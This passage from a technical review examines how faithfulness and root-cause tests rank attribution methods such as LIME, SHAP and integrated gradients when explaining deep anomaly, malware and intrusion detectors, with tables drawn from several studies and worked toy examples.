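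The first half of that claim holds up, but the second half appears to be a mistake. The proof treats a coefficient as positive that, by the paper's own formula, has the sign of the correlation. There is also a simple check. Reversing the sign of the second sensor's readings turns a correlation of $-0.99$ into $+0.99$ without adding or removing any information, so the error rates must be the same in both cases. Fang and Blum report simulations that agree with their theorem, which is hard to reconcile with this symmetry. From their formula for a constant attack on Gaussian data, the Shapley test separates attacked from normal readings better than the single term by a factor of

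$$\frac{2-\rho^2}{\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(4-3\rho^2)}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. This is greater than 1 for any correlation other than zero, positive or negative, and about 1.57 at 0.8.

The two papers therefore describe opposite effects of the same dependence. The first sensor's Shapley value includes a comparison with the second. If the second sensor is healthy, the comparison cancels their shared noise and makes an attack on the first easier to see, but if the second sensor is the one under attack, it makes the first look responsible. An operator looking at a new alert doesn't yet know which case applies.

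## Tests of faithfulness that alter the input

Researchers can't check an attribution against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance how much each sensor or event contributed to a deep detector's score. Instead, they alter the input that raised the alert, run the detector again, and check whether the score changes as the attribution implies. In several such comparisons, LIME or SHAP ranks well below methods that use a network's internals. The reliability of those rankings depends on how each test alters the input.

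### Four measures

One measure is the surrogate's fit to the detector near the alert. The tester scores a fresh set of altered windows, compares the scores with the surrogate's predictions, and reports $R^2$ or the mean squared error. A related measure, infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the surrogate's intercept and tests only the attribution. For units that are either on or off, it is

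$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Big(\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\phi_j-\big(v(\mathbf{1})-v(z)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The sum of the removed units' attributions is the predicted drop in score, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. A lower value means a more faithful explanation.

A deletion curve plots the score as the tester removes units in order of attribution, largest first. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts with every unit in the window replaced and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good. In the made-up fraud example, where the alert scores 14, removing the transfer first lowers the score to 0, while removing the password change first lowers it to 2. The insertion curve is less informative here because 12 of the 14 points depend on all three events, so the score stays at 2 or below until the last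 event returns, whatever the order.

The tester can also remove units or groups of units and compute the correlation between their attributions and the resulting drops in score. The correlation can reach its maximum of 1 even when the attributions don't equal the drops. Removing the password change, the login or the transfer lowers the fraud score by 12, 12 or 14 points, respectively. SHAP's shares of 4, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with these drops, although each is 8 points too small. The same shares gave a surrogate with a negative $R^2$.

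Finally, one can measure the share of alerts that turn normal when the top-ranked units are replaced, which Han and colleagues call the label flipping rate. It is close to what an operator cares about, but it needs a random ranking for comparison. With a threshold of 9, removing any one of the three fraud events cancels the alert, so even a random ranking would get a perfect result.

### When the test and the explainer remove units in the same way

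These measures depend on which units the tester removes together. The table gives the infidelity of four attributions for the fraud alert under two ways of removing events.

| Attribution (password, login, transfer) | One event removed at a time | All eight coalitions equally often |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide kernel: 3, 3, 5 | 81 | 45 |
| SHAP: 4, 4, 6 | 64 | 30 |
| LIME, narrow limit: 12, 12, 14 | 0 | 126 |
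| Best possible for the last column: 6, 6, 8 | 36 | 18 |

Narrow-kernel LIME has a perfect score in one column and by far the worst in the other. Wide-kernel LIME does worse than SHAP in both. Its surrogate fitted the eight scores much better, but that fit relied on an intercept of −3, which infidelity ignores.

Sarpong and Commey report a general result that explains the table. For any fixed way of altering the input, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to the resulting score changes. LIME's procedure is nearly the same. An explainer that samples the same alterations as the test is therefore fitted to what the test measures, and a good result may show only that the two match.

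The same problem arises with replacement values. If LIME and the test both insert training averages, LIME has already measured how the detector responds to them, whereas a SHAP explanation that used stored normal windows describes how the detector responds to those windows. Giving every method the same replacement values makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies only to those values.

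### Scores for windows the detector has never seen

Removing units can also produce windows unlike any in the training data. In the tank example, the detector scores the squared difference between two level sensors. Sensor A falsely reads 10, sensor B correctly reads 4, and the alert scores 36. A deletion test ranks first the sensor whose replacement lowers the score more.

| Replacement value | Score after replacing A | Score after replacing B | Sensor that should rank first |
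|---|---|---|---|
| 4, a normal level | 0 | 36 | A |
| 6, the average | 4 | 16 | A |
| 8, a normal level | 16 | 4 | B |
| 0 | 16 | 100 | A |

The normal level that the tester inserts determines whether the attacked sensor or the healthy one should rank first. Replacing the healthy sensor's readings with zeros nearly triples the score.

This problem is worse for anomaly detectors than for ordinary classifiers, which may give almost any output for an unfamiliar window. Engineers train anomaly detectors to give such windows high scores, so an unrealistic replacement tends to keep the score up, which can make a correct explanation look wrong.

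In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the part of a series that an explanation marked as important, replaced the rest with zeros, averages or values sampled from the dataset, and measured how far the result moved from the original data. They used two statistical distances, both zero for identical distributions. On artificial data with four variables and 200 time steps, one of these, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.739 for zeros, 0.455 for averages and 0.721 for sampled values. Their own method, TimeX++, trains a network to fill in the rest realistically and reached 0.038, though its training directly penalises this divergence.

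The other distance, maximum mean discrepancy, gave a different order, with sampled values closest to the data (0.026), followed by averages (0.074) and zeros (0.248). So it isn't settled which simple replacement is the most realistic.

Zheng and colleagues also removed the top-ranked 10% of values from real recordings and measured how well a Transformer classifier still performed. If the explanation is good, removing these values should lower performance sharply. On data from a boiler with mechanical faults, an older method called Dynamask looked no better than random when the removed values were replaced with averages (0.808 against 0.814), but much better when they were replaced with zeros (0.555 against 0.895). On an activity-recognition dataset, TimeX++ came first with averages and its predecessor TimeX came first with zeros, although TimeX's lead was small compared with the spread between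 runs. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP, but the deletion tests in the studies below also require choosing a replacement value.

Results also depend on the class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer and colleagues (2025) found that such tests respond strongly for some classes and weakly for others, which they attribute to biases the classifiers learned. For example, if a classifier labels any heavily altered window as normal, deleting values from an attack window lowers the attack probability quickly, even in random order, while deleting them from a normal window changes the output little in any order. An average over both classes would then depend partly on how many windows of each class the test included.

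One remedy is to retrain the model, as in ROAR, which Sarpong and Commey describe as one of the more defensible options. The tester removes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model, and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss after random removal. The altered inputs no longer fall outside the model's training data, but the new model is not the one being explained. If two sensors measure the same tank and the original detector used only one of them, a retrained detector could use the other and lose no accuracy, even if the explanation was right.

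Another check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and keeps the input unchanged. If an attribution stays the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, and an uninformative method can still pass it.

### A code analyser and three malware detectors

In the best-known comparison in security, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues used deletion curves to test six explanation methods on four systems. Two of the systems take sequences as input. VulDeePecker uses an LSTM to find vulnerabilities in 50-token snippets of C and C++ code, and DAMD uses a convolutional network to find malware in the instructions of Android apps. The other two, Mimicus+ and Drebin+, use fixed lists of features from PDF files and Android apps, respectively.

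The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| System | Size of input | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 50 tokens | 0.571 | 0.869 | 0.574 |
| Mimicus+ | 135 features | 0.257 | 0.565 | 0.206 |
| Drebin+ | thousands of features | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.446 |
| DAMD | up to 520,000 instructions | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.499 |

Warnecke and colleagues conclude that white-box methods are better for security, and recommend integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network while preserving its total. On the LSTM, however, LIME did as well as integrated gradients. LIME's disadvantage grows with input size, probably because of the sampling. Each explanation used 500 altered inputs, which is ten per token for VulDeePecker but about one per thousand instructions for the longest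 apps. The four networks also differ in design, so input size may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern suggests LIME with sensible units could do better on long sequences than it did in these tests.

SHAP's result on the code analyser is harder to explain. Fifty tokens is not many, and Warnecke and colleagues describe both LIME and SHAP as setting random parts of the input to zero, which is also how they deleted tokens in the test. One possible reason is that the first steps of a deletion curve depend on inputs close to the original. Their version of LIME gives these inputs the most weight, while KernelSHAP gives just as much weight to inputs that are almost empty. This would make SHAP less suited to the test without making its Shapley values wrong, but it is unclear whether it explains a gap this large.

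They also measured sparsity, meaning how concentrated an explanation is on a few features. They scaled the attributions to between −1 and 1, calculated the share that fell within each distance of zero, and took the area under the resulting curve. A higher score means a sparser explanation. For the code analyser, SHAP scored 0.813, LIME 0.745 and integrated gradients 0.839. SHAP's explanations were sparser than LIME's but did worse in the deletion test, so an analyst who chose between the two by sparsity would have picked the less faithful one.

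One code snippet in the study shows why an explanation that finds the real fault may still not be faithful to the network. The program reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it with a call to `memmove`. LIME highlighted that call, while integrated gradients highlighted an earlier call, `wmemset`, which LIME marked as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would prefer LIME's answer, since the copying causes the overflow. But only changing the two calls and measuring the network's response can establish which one the network relied on.

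The class also mattered in the malware study, where SHAP returned only zeros for one harmless Android app. Most features that Drebin+ uses point towards harmless software, so removing features at random can leave the label unchanged and give the regression no variation to fit. A deletion test on such an app could have the same problem.

### DeepAID's comparison on unsupervised detectors

Warnecke and colleagues studied classifiers. Han and colleagues tested DeepAID, their search for a nearby normal version of an alert, on Kitsune and DeepLog, two detectors trained only on normal data. Kitsune uses autoencoders to find intrusions in network traffic, scoring one vector of more than 100 statistics per packet. These statistics summarise recent traffic, but the autoencoders do not take a sequence as input, whereas DeepLog takes a sequence of log keys.

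Han and colleagues measured the label flipping rate while varying how many features each explanation could use. DeepAID flipped far more alerts than the alternatives, and they report that it exceeded the others by more than 50% when explanations used only 10% of the features. LIME did poorly, as did LEMNA, a black-box method for security that fits a mixture of linear models and encourages neighbouring features to have similar coefficients. They conclude that explanation methods for supervised models are unsuitable for unsupervised detectors, but they did not include SHAP in the comparison.

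That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT did not explain the detectors themselves. Han and colleagues generated additional anomalies, trained a separate supervised network to approximate the boundary between normal and abnormal data, and applied the three methods to that network. If the detector raised an alert because of packet sizes but the network separated the same data by packet counts, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the network would name packet counts, and replacing them might not clear the alert.

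LIME also did not need the stand-in, since it requires only a numeric output and could have explained Kitsune's reconstruction error directly. Explaining that error has its own complications, but it would have tested LIME on Kitsune itself.

The label flipping rate also favours DeepAID. It measures how often a method's changes bring the score just under the threshold, and DeepAID searches specifically for such changes. LIME only ranks features and does not propose new values for them. DeepAID's advantage matters to an operator who wants to know the smallest change that would have prevented an alert, but it is weaker evidence of which method better describes the score as a whole.

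### An LSTM that ranks intrusion alerts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues, 2025) compared four explanation methods on real alerts from Tallinn University of Technology. A rule-based system had collected the alerts over 60 days, and analysts had labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained an LSTM on a balanced sample of these groups, and it misclassified only 15 of 4,000 test cases.

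The network is an LSTM, but each input is a single record summarising one group of alerts, with fields such as the number of alerts, the port and the similarity to earlier groups. The study therefore does not test explanations of how the order of events affects the network's output.

Faithfulness was measured in two ways on 2,000 test cases. The correlation measure replaces random subsets of features with a baseline value and compares the change in the network's output with the sum of the subset's attributions. The monotonicity measure adds features in order of importance and checks whether the probability changes accordingly. On both measures, a higher score indicates a more faithful explanation.

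| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 74% |

DeepLIFT ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other three methods changes, even though both tests are meant to measure faithfulness and use the same network and data. Integrated gradients is last on one measure and second on the other, and the order of LIME and SHAP reverses.

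The SHAP version here was DeepSHAP, so the result doesn't apply to KernelSHAP. The gap between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT (0.40 and 0.76) is surprising because DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The main difference between the methods is that DeepSHAP compares the input with a background set, whereas DeepLIFT compares it with a single reference. If the test's baseline matched DeepLIFT's reference, that by itself would give DeepLIFT an advantage. Kalakoti and colleagues don't report the baseline value, and the two methods came from different software, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

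### Perturbations that obey protocol rules

Network records follow rules that LIME's random changes can break. The longest packet in a connection can't be shorter than the average packet, and TCP-only flags must be zero when the connection uses another protocol. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) repaired the altered records to obey such rules and tested whether this changed the explanations.

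Their audit covers four public intrusion datasets and three kinds of model, a fully connected neural network and two ensembles of decision trees (random forest and XGBoost). All three take single flow records as input, not sequences. The test replaces the top-ranked features with their averages and correlates the size of the attributions with the drop in the true class's score.

With ordinary perturbations, the neural network's mean correlation over the four datasets was 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. With the rules applied, LIME's mean fell to −0.07, while SHAP's was almost unchanged at 0.62. The table shows LIME's correlation with and without the rules.

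| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |
| Mean | 0.28 → −0.07 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.18 |

All three models improved on NSL-KDD, and the random forest improved on average, so these results do not show that realistic perturbations make LIME worse in general.

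It is also doubtful that the neural network's explanations became less faithful. The test replaces features with averages, which can break the same rules that the repaired version of LIME enforces. For example, averaging the columns that encode the protocol produces a connection that is partly TCP and partly something else. The test therefore checks the repaired explanations against the network's response to records that the repaired version excludes. Ordinary LIME, which also uses impossible records, may have had an advantage. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements can break the rules and plan to measure how often they do.

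Unlike the original, the repaired version also draws each altered record's protocol from the training data, regardless of the protocol in the alert, so it may compare the alert with records quite unlike it. For SHAP, the repair applied only to KernelSHAP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report which version of SHAP explained the neural network, so the stable 0.62 may come from a method whose coalitions they never repaired.

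They also prove a theorem that supports using only records that obey the rules. If two models return the same information for every such record, an explainer that queries only those records, and makes the same random choices for both models, gives both the same attribution. The result also applies to faithfulness tests whose altered records obey the rules.

Ignoring a detector's response to records that break protocol rules is safer than ignoring its response to all abnormal data, because the latter would hide the detector's most important checks. No attacker can produce a connection whose longest packet is shorter than its average packet, so the detector's response to such a record matters in practice only if a fault in the software that calculates the features can produce one.

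Another experiment in the audit uses no replacement values. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used each method's average attributions to decide which features to drop, then trained new classifiers on the rest. Dropping 85.3% of the features according to the rule-respecting SHAP ranking from the neural network lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 0.68 percentage points. Dropping 84.3% according to the equivalent LIME ranking lowered it by 4.27 points. This is better evidence against the repaired LIME than the correlation of −0.07, because the new classifiers were trained on the reduced data.

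Even so, the experiment measures how useful the features are more than how faithful the explanations are to the original network. Chi-squared selection, a statistical method that does not use the network, removed 80.6% of the features and lost only 0.87 points.

### Three comparisons, three orders

The three studies with numerical results place the same methods in different orders.

| Study | Model and input | Measure | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
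|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | LSTM, sequence of 50 code tokens | Deletion area, lower is better | 0.869 | 0.571 | 0.574 | not tested |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | LSTM, single alert-group record | Correlation, higher is better | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Fully connected network, single flow record | Correlation, higher is better | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

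SHAP ranks last in the first study, close to LIME in the second and first in the third. Integrated gradients is level with the leader in the first study, last in the second and second in the third. The studies use different versions of SHAP, different networks and different replacement values, so the reversals cannot be attributed to any one cause. An engineer choosing a method for a new detector would do better to run a deletion test on that detector, with at least two replacement values and a random ranking for comparison, than to adopt the winner of a published study. All three models in the table are supervised classifiers, and only the code analyser reads a sequence.

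### What an attribution cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that better tests would not remove. It applies to methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and whose attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to a change in its input.

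Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their claim is broader than the theorem, which applies only to methods with the two stated properties and to particular questions about a model's behaviour.

The fraud example was a small case of this problem. Two detectors had identical Shapley values for an alert, but only one still raised it without the password change. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which doesn't force its attributions to add up, but LIME has the same problem because three coefficients and an intercept can't represent eight independent scores.

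A single model run can show whether the alert survives without the password change, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated evaluations of the model when the question is concrete enough. The theorem describes what can happen in a flexible class of models, but a particular detector may be nearly additive around a particular alert, in which case its attributions predict its behaviour well. The surrogate's fit to fresh coalitions gives some evidence of whether the detector is nearly additive there.

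In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct classifiers for which irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose observed values fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

A made-up detector with two units, A and B, shows how this can happen:

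| Units kept | none | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

As long as A keeps its observed value, the score is 14 regardless of B, so only A is relevant. But the Shapley value of A is $\tfrac12[(14-10)+(14-18)]=0$, and that of B is $\tfrac12[(18-10)+(14-14)]=4$. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to B. A deletion test would expose the mismatch, since replacing B in the alert leaves the score at 14.

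The Shapley values are defensible here because B does affect the score when A is absent, and Shapley values are meant to average over such cases, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance only considers what guarantees the observed prediction. This defence is mathematically sound but of little help to an operator, who is likely to read a value of zero as "this sensor doesn't matter".

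A second reply is that the fault lies in the value function, not in Shapley's rule. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves later proposed, with Létoffé, scoring each coalition by whether it guarantees the prediction. In the example, coalitions containing A would then score 1 and the others 0, so A would get all the credit. However, checking a guarantee over every possible input is far harder than running a deep detector on a few thousand samples. The original examples also don't show how often such failures occur in detectors trained on real data.

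### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

A faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether common benchmark scores predict usefulness. They compared eight definitions of Shapley values that replace missing features in different ways, such as with zeros, averages or values from stored cases. To remove differences in software and sampling, they trained networks to produce all eight in the same way.

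The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. Each saw cases with different explanations in random order, as well as cases with no explanation. They did not know which definition was in use, and the screen layout stayed the same. Participants decided whether a case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The insertion and deletion benchmarks conflicted. Definitions that concentrated credit on a few features tended to do well on insertion curves, while those that changed little when the input changed slightly did better on deletion curves. Replacing features with zero gave the best deletion result, but its rankings differed from those of the definitions based on real data.

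Neither sparsity nor faithfulness scores reliably predicted how clear participants found an explanation or how useful it was for their decisions. Under every definition, participants' decisions were no more accurate with explanations than without them. Explanations consistently made participants more confident, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

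The models in this audit were logistic regression and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and their inputs were tables of features instead of sequences. An explanation might help more when the reviewer would otherwise have to search through hundreds of log entries. The participants' task also differed from debugging a detector. Engineers who are debugging need a faithful explanation even if it is unpleasant to read, because a clear but unfaithful one could lead them to repair the wrong part of the model.

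## Tests against anomalies whose cause is known

Some tests compare an explanation with the monitored system, rather than with the detector as deletion tests and similar tests do. Researchers introduce a fault, or use a recording of one whose cause they know, and check how high the explanation ranks the part that failed. This measures root-cause accuracy, which matters most to an operator who needs a list of places to check.

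These tests evaluate the detector and the explanation method together. In attack 19 on SWaT, which targeted the analyser AIT504, ShaTS gave that analyser 91.7% of the attribution for a classifier whose training data included attacks. Mishra and colleagues applied a different method to a detector trained only on normal data, and the analyser got about 1%, outside the top five. When attack 20 hit the same analyser, their method gave it 92.5%. A high rank for the true cause doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, and a low rank can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the detector reacted to something else, which this kind of test can't distinguish.

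### Borrowing readings from similar normal windows

Mishra and colleagues, most of them at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), designed their method to find root causes. To judge one sensor in an alert, it sets that sensor aside and looks for the three normal windows in which all the other sensors behave most like they do in the alert. It then pastes the sensor's readings from each of these windows into the alert and records how much the score drops. The attribution is the average drop:

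$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{W'}\Big[f(W)-f\big(W\text{ with sensor }j\text{ taken from }W'\big)\Big].$$

SWaT has 51 devices, so one alert needs $51\times3=153$ altered windows. Each window has 50 time steps, or 2,550 readings, and many of these are irrelevant to how similar two windows are, so the search compares short summaries instead. In one variant, a variational autoencoder (VAE), a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, compresses each window to eight numbers. The other variant uses ten numbers from UMAP, a technique that places similar windows close together.

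The tank example shows when this could work. Sensor A falsely reads 10, sensor B correctly reads 4, and the normal windows have both sensors at 4 or both at 8. Replacing A's reading with 4, to match B, lowers the score from 36 to 0. The normal window closest to A's reading is the one at 8, so B's reading is replaced with 8, which lowers the score to 4. Drops of 36 and 32 barely distinguish the two sensors. If dozens of other devices also indicate a level of 4, the search finds the window at 4 in both cases. Replacing A then still lowers the score by 36, but replacing B doesn't change it, because B gets its own reading back. The method should therefore work best when one device is wrong and the rest still show the plant's true state, and less well when a fault disturbs much of the plant.

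Mishra and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difference between this attribution and one that uses randomly chosen normal windows. The bound is the detector's greatest sensitivity to the sensor multiplied by a distance between the sensor's usual readings and its readings in similar conditions. They call the difference a bias of random replacement, but the bound doesn't show which of the two attributions is closer to the cause.

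### Recall on SWaT and the score for guessing

They tested the method on SWaT and on ten variables from MSDS, a dataset from a cloud-computing system with scripted faults. They measured top-K recall.

A random ranking also finds some of the responsible sensors. With $d$ sensors, each one is in the top K with probability $K/d$, so the expected recall is $K/d$ however many sensors are responsible. This is $3/51\approx0.059$ for the top three of 51 sensors and 0.30 for the top three of ten variables.

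| Method | SWaT, top 3 | SWaT, top 5 | SWaT, top 10 | MSDS, top 3 | MSDS, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.311 | 0.467 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 | 0.915 | 0.986 |
| Conditional, VAE search | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Conditional, UMAP search | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

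KernelSHAP did no better than guessing on either dataset. The SWaT scores are averages over 36 attacks, so KernelSHAP's 0.055 is equivalent to finding the cause of two attacks, and guessing would find 2.1. The ShaTS score is equivalent to about 14 attacks, and that of the better conditional variant to about 19.

The SWaT figures in the table are for a VAE detector. Mishra and colleagues repeated the top-three test with an ordinary autoencoder, an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer. Across all five detectors, recall ranged from 0.041 to 0.097 for KernelSHAP, 0.332 to 0.475 for ShaTS, 0.425 to 0.564 for the VAE search and 0.402 to 0.569 for the UMAP search. Both conditional variants beat ShaTS on every detector, which is stronger evidence than a single comparison. But in the table's top-five column, the UMAP search leads ShaTS by only 0.010, or less than half an attack.

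The comparison also included AERCA, which looks for causal links between the variables instead of explaining a separate detector's score. AERCA scored only 0.290 on SWaT but 0.908 on MSDS, nearly equal to ShaTS's result there. High root-cause accuracy on MSDS is therefore weak evidence that a method has described a detector.

Even the VAE search had no responsible sensor in its top three for 14 of the 36 attacks. Timing explains some of these misses. A separate measure takes the harmonic mean of how early a responsible sensor enters the top three and how much of the attack it stays there. Attack 36 has a recall of zero but scores 0.716 on this measure, which is only possible if a responsible sensor was in the top three for at least 56% of the attack, so an operator watching the list as it changed could have found the cause.

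Mishra and colleagues also measured how much of the total attribution went to the responsible sensors in the top three. ShaTS scored 0.122 and the VAE search 0.245, so the conditional method distinguished the responsible sensors more clearly. The exact values are doubtful because the published formula divides by the number of responsible sensors and so can't exceed 0.5 when there are two, but they report 0.688 for one attack with two targets.

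### Why KernelSHAP did no better than guessing

Mishra and colleagues attribute the poor results of older methods to unrealistic replacements, which ignore how sensors depend on each other. That can't be the main reason for KernelSHAP's result, because ShaTS also fills in missing readings from stored windows without matching them to the alert, and its recall on SWaT was seven times that of KernelSHAP.

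A shortage of samples is a more plausible explanation. Mishra and colleagues don't report what KernelSHAP treated as a unit, how many coalitions it sampled or which background set it used. If it treated every cell as a unit, as in the ShaTS experiments, it had to estimate 2,550 attributions. The software's default of 2,048 coalitions plus two per unit would give 7,148 coalitions, fewer than three per cell.

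But a shortage of samples doesn't fully explain the result on MSDS. A window there has only 500 cells, so the default would give about six coalitions per cell. In the ShaTS experiments, KernelSHAP had about five coalitions per cell and still ranked the attacked device first in 5 or 6 of 21 attacks, far more often than guessing among 44 devices would. However, those experiments explained a classifier trained on attacks, which may have been easier to explain.

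Recent SHAP software keeps only ten units by default, which could explain the rest, because at least 41 of the 51 sensors would then tie for last place. This is a guess, since Mishra and colleagues don't state which version or setting they used, and an ordinary set-up mistake could also be the cause. The result is a good reason not to run KernelSHAP cell by cell on long windows, but it isn't evidence against Shapley values, which ShaTS also estimates.

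### What the winning method changed

Unlike ShaTS, the conditional method matches the replacement readings to the alert. It also removes one sensor at a time instead of averaging over coalitions, so its attributions are not Shapley values. For the fraud alert, it would give the password change, the login and the transfer 12, 12 and 14 points, as narrow-kernel LIME does, instead of 4, 4 and 6.

Testing which change helped would require removing single sensors and replacing their readings with those from random normal windows. Mishra and colleagues define this version and show a heatmap where it spreads the attribution over several wrong sensors, but they report no recall for it. The number of neighbours made little difference. With the VAE search, top-three recall was 0.472 with one neighbour, 0.537 with three and 0.550 with fifty. So the replacements don't have to come from the few closest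 windows, but they may still need to come from similar ones.

Removing sensors one at a time is known to underrate redundant sensors. If an attacker falsifies two sensors and either one alone would trigger the alert, restoring one of them changes little, so both get low attributions. The results for individual attacks fit this pattern. At least twelve of the 36 attacks had several targets, since the method found only some of them or found more than one. The VAE search had an average top-three recall of 0.28 on these attacks, compared with 0.67 on the other 24. Redundancy is only one possible cause, since some targets may have barely affected the detector. Shapley values would handle redundant sensors better because they include coalitions in which both sensors are absent.

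The choice of search also changed the explanation of the same detector. In the attack on the inlet valve MV101, the VAE search ranked the valve in the top three, while the UMAP search left it out of the top ten. An operator would prefer the VAE result, but the comparison doesn't show which input the detector relied on.

Recall with the VAE search fell from 0.592 for windows of 5 steps to 0.287 for windows of 500. Mishra and colleagues used 50 steps in the main comparison as a compromise between recall and the timing measure, so they didn't pick the length that gave the best recall.

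They also applied the method to an industrial blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They injected spikes, drifts, signal losses and other faults into known sensors and report that the method consistently found them. Process engineers agreed with the explanations of nearly all the anomalies they examined. For the furnace, the study gives no success rates and no comparison with another method. Experts may also agree with an explanation more readily once they have seen it.

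### Accurate detectors that point to the wrong metrics

Stanzione and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 that tests how well a detector's separate errors for each feature explain the anomalies it finds. Every reconstruction or prediction detector already computes these errors. They ran a storage cluster of three servers for 18 hours at a time and recorded 171 metrics once a minute. During many of the 215 runs they disconnected disks, cut off or slowed down servers, or killed storage processes.

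From 18 detectors, the researchers chose three that detected the failures well: a reconstruction network, a forecasting network and a clustering method. They ranked the metrics by their contribution to each detector's score and compared the rankings with the labels, which cover only the targeted parts. All three detectors did barely better than a random ranking.

Their measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), adds up credit for each labelled metric, with less credit for metrics ranked lower, and divides the total by the highest possible total. The score of a random ranking depends heavily on how many metrics are labelled. A single disk failure has 4 labelled metrics on average, and simultaneous failures of storage processes have about 140. If NDCG covers the full ranking, a random ranking scores about 0.28 for disk failures and 0.95 for process failures. This probably explains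 why the detectors' rankings looked worst for disk failures and best for process failures.

The cluster's design makes the cause hard to find. When a disk disappears, the system rebuilds the lost data on healthy disks, which then become unusually busy. When a server drops out, about a third of client requests fail and traffic changes across the cluster. A detector can correctly raise an alert based on these consequences while most of its error lies in the metrics of healthy parts.

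If most of such a detector's score comes from the healthy disks, an explanation that attributed it to the broken one would be unfaithful. SHAP might still do somewhat better than the raw errors at identifying the broken disk, since it could trace an error on a healthy disk back to the broken disk's readings if the network used them for its prediction. An experiment by Antwarg and colleagues suggests that this wouldn't help much. They added a layer to an autoencoder to compute its total error, explained that total with KernelSHAP, and found that in most cases the top features were those with the largest errors. Stanzione and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP, so it's unknown how either would do on their data.

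Results can be better for simpler models. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin simulated thruster and reaction wheel faults and used random forests to detect them from physics-based features. LIME and SHAP explanations of the random forests both attributed the faults accurately, but these models were supervised classifiers, not deep sequence detectors.

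### Models with a known right answer

Some researchers avoid the mismatch between what a detector relies on and what caused the anomaly by building a model whose workings they know. They can then derive the correct explanation from the model, so a wrong ranking comes from the explanation method.

Antwarg and colleagues built "perfect" autoencoders by setting the weights by hand. Their artificial records had six features, with $x_5=x_1+x_2$ and $x_6=x_3+x_4$, and they created 5,000 anomalies by overwriting $x_5$ or $x_6$ with a random number. One network computed $x_5$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$. Others used the same relationship in reverse, for example by computing $x_1$ as $x_5-x_2$.

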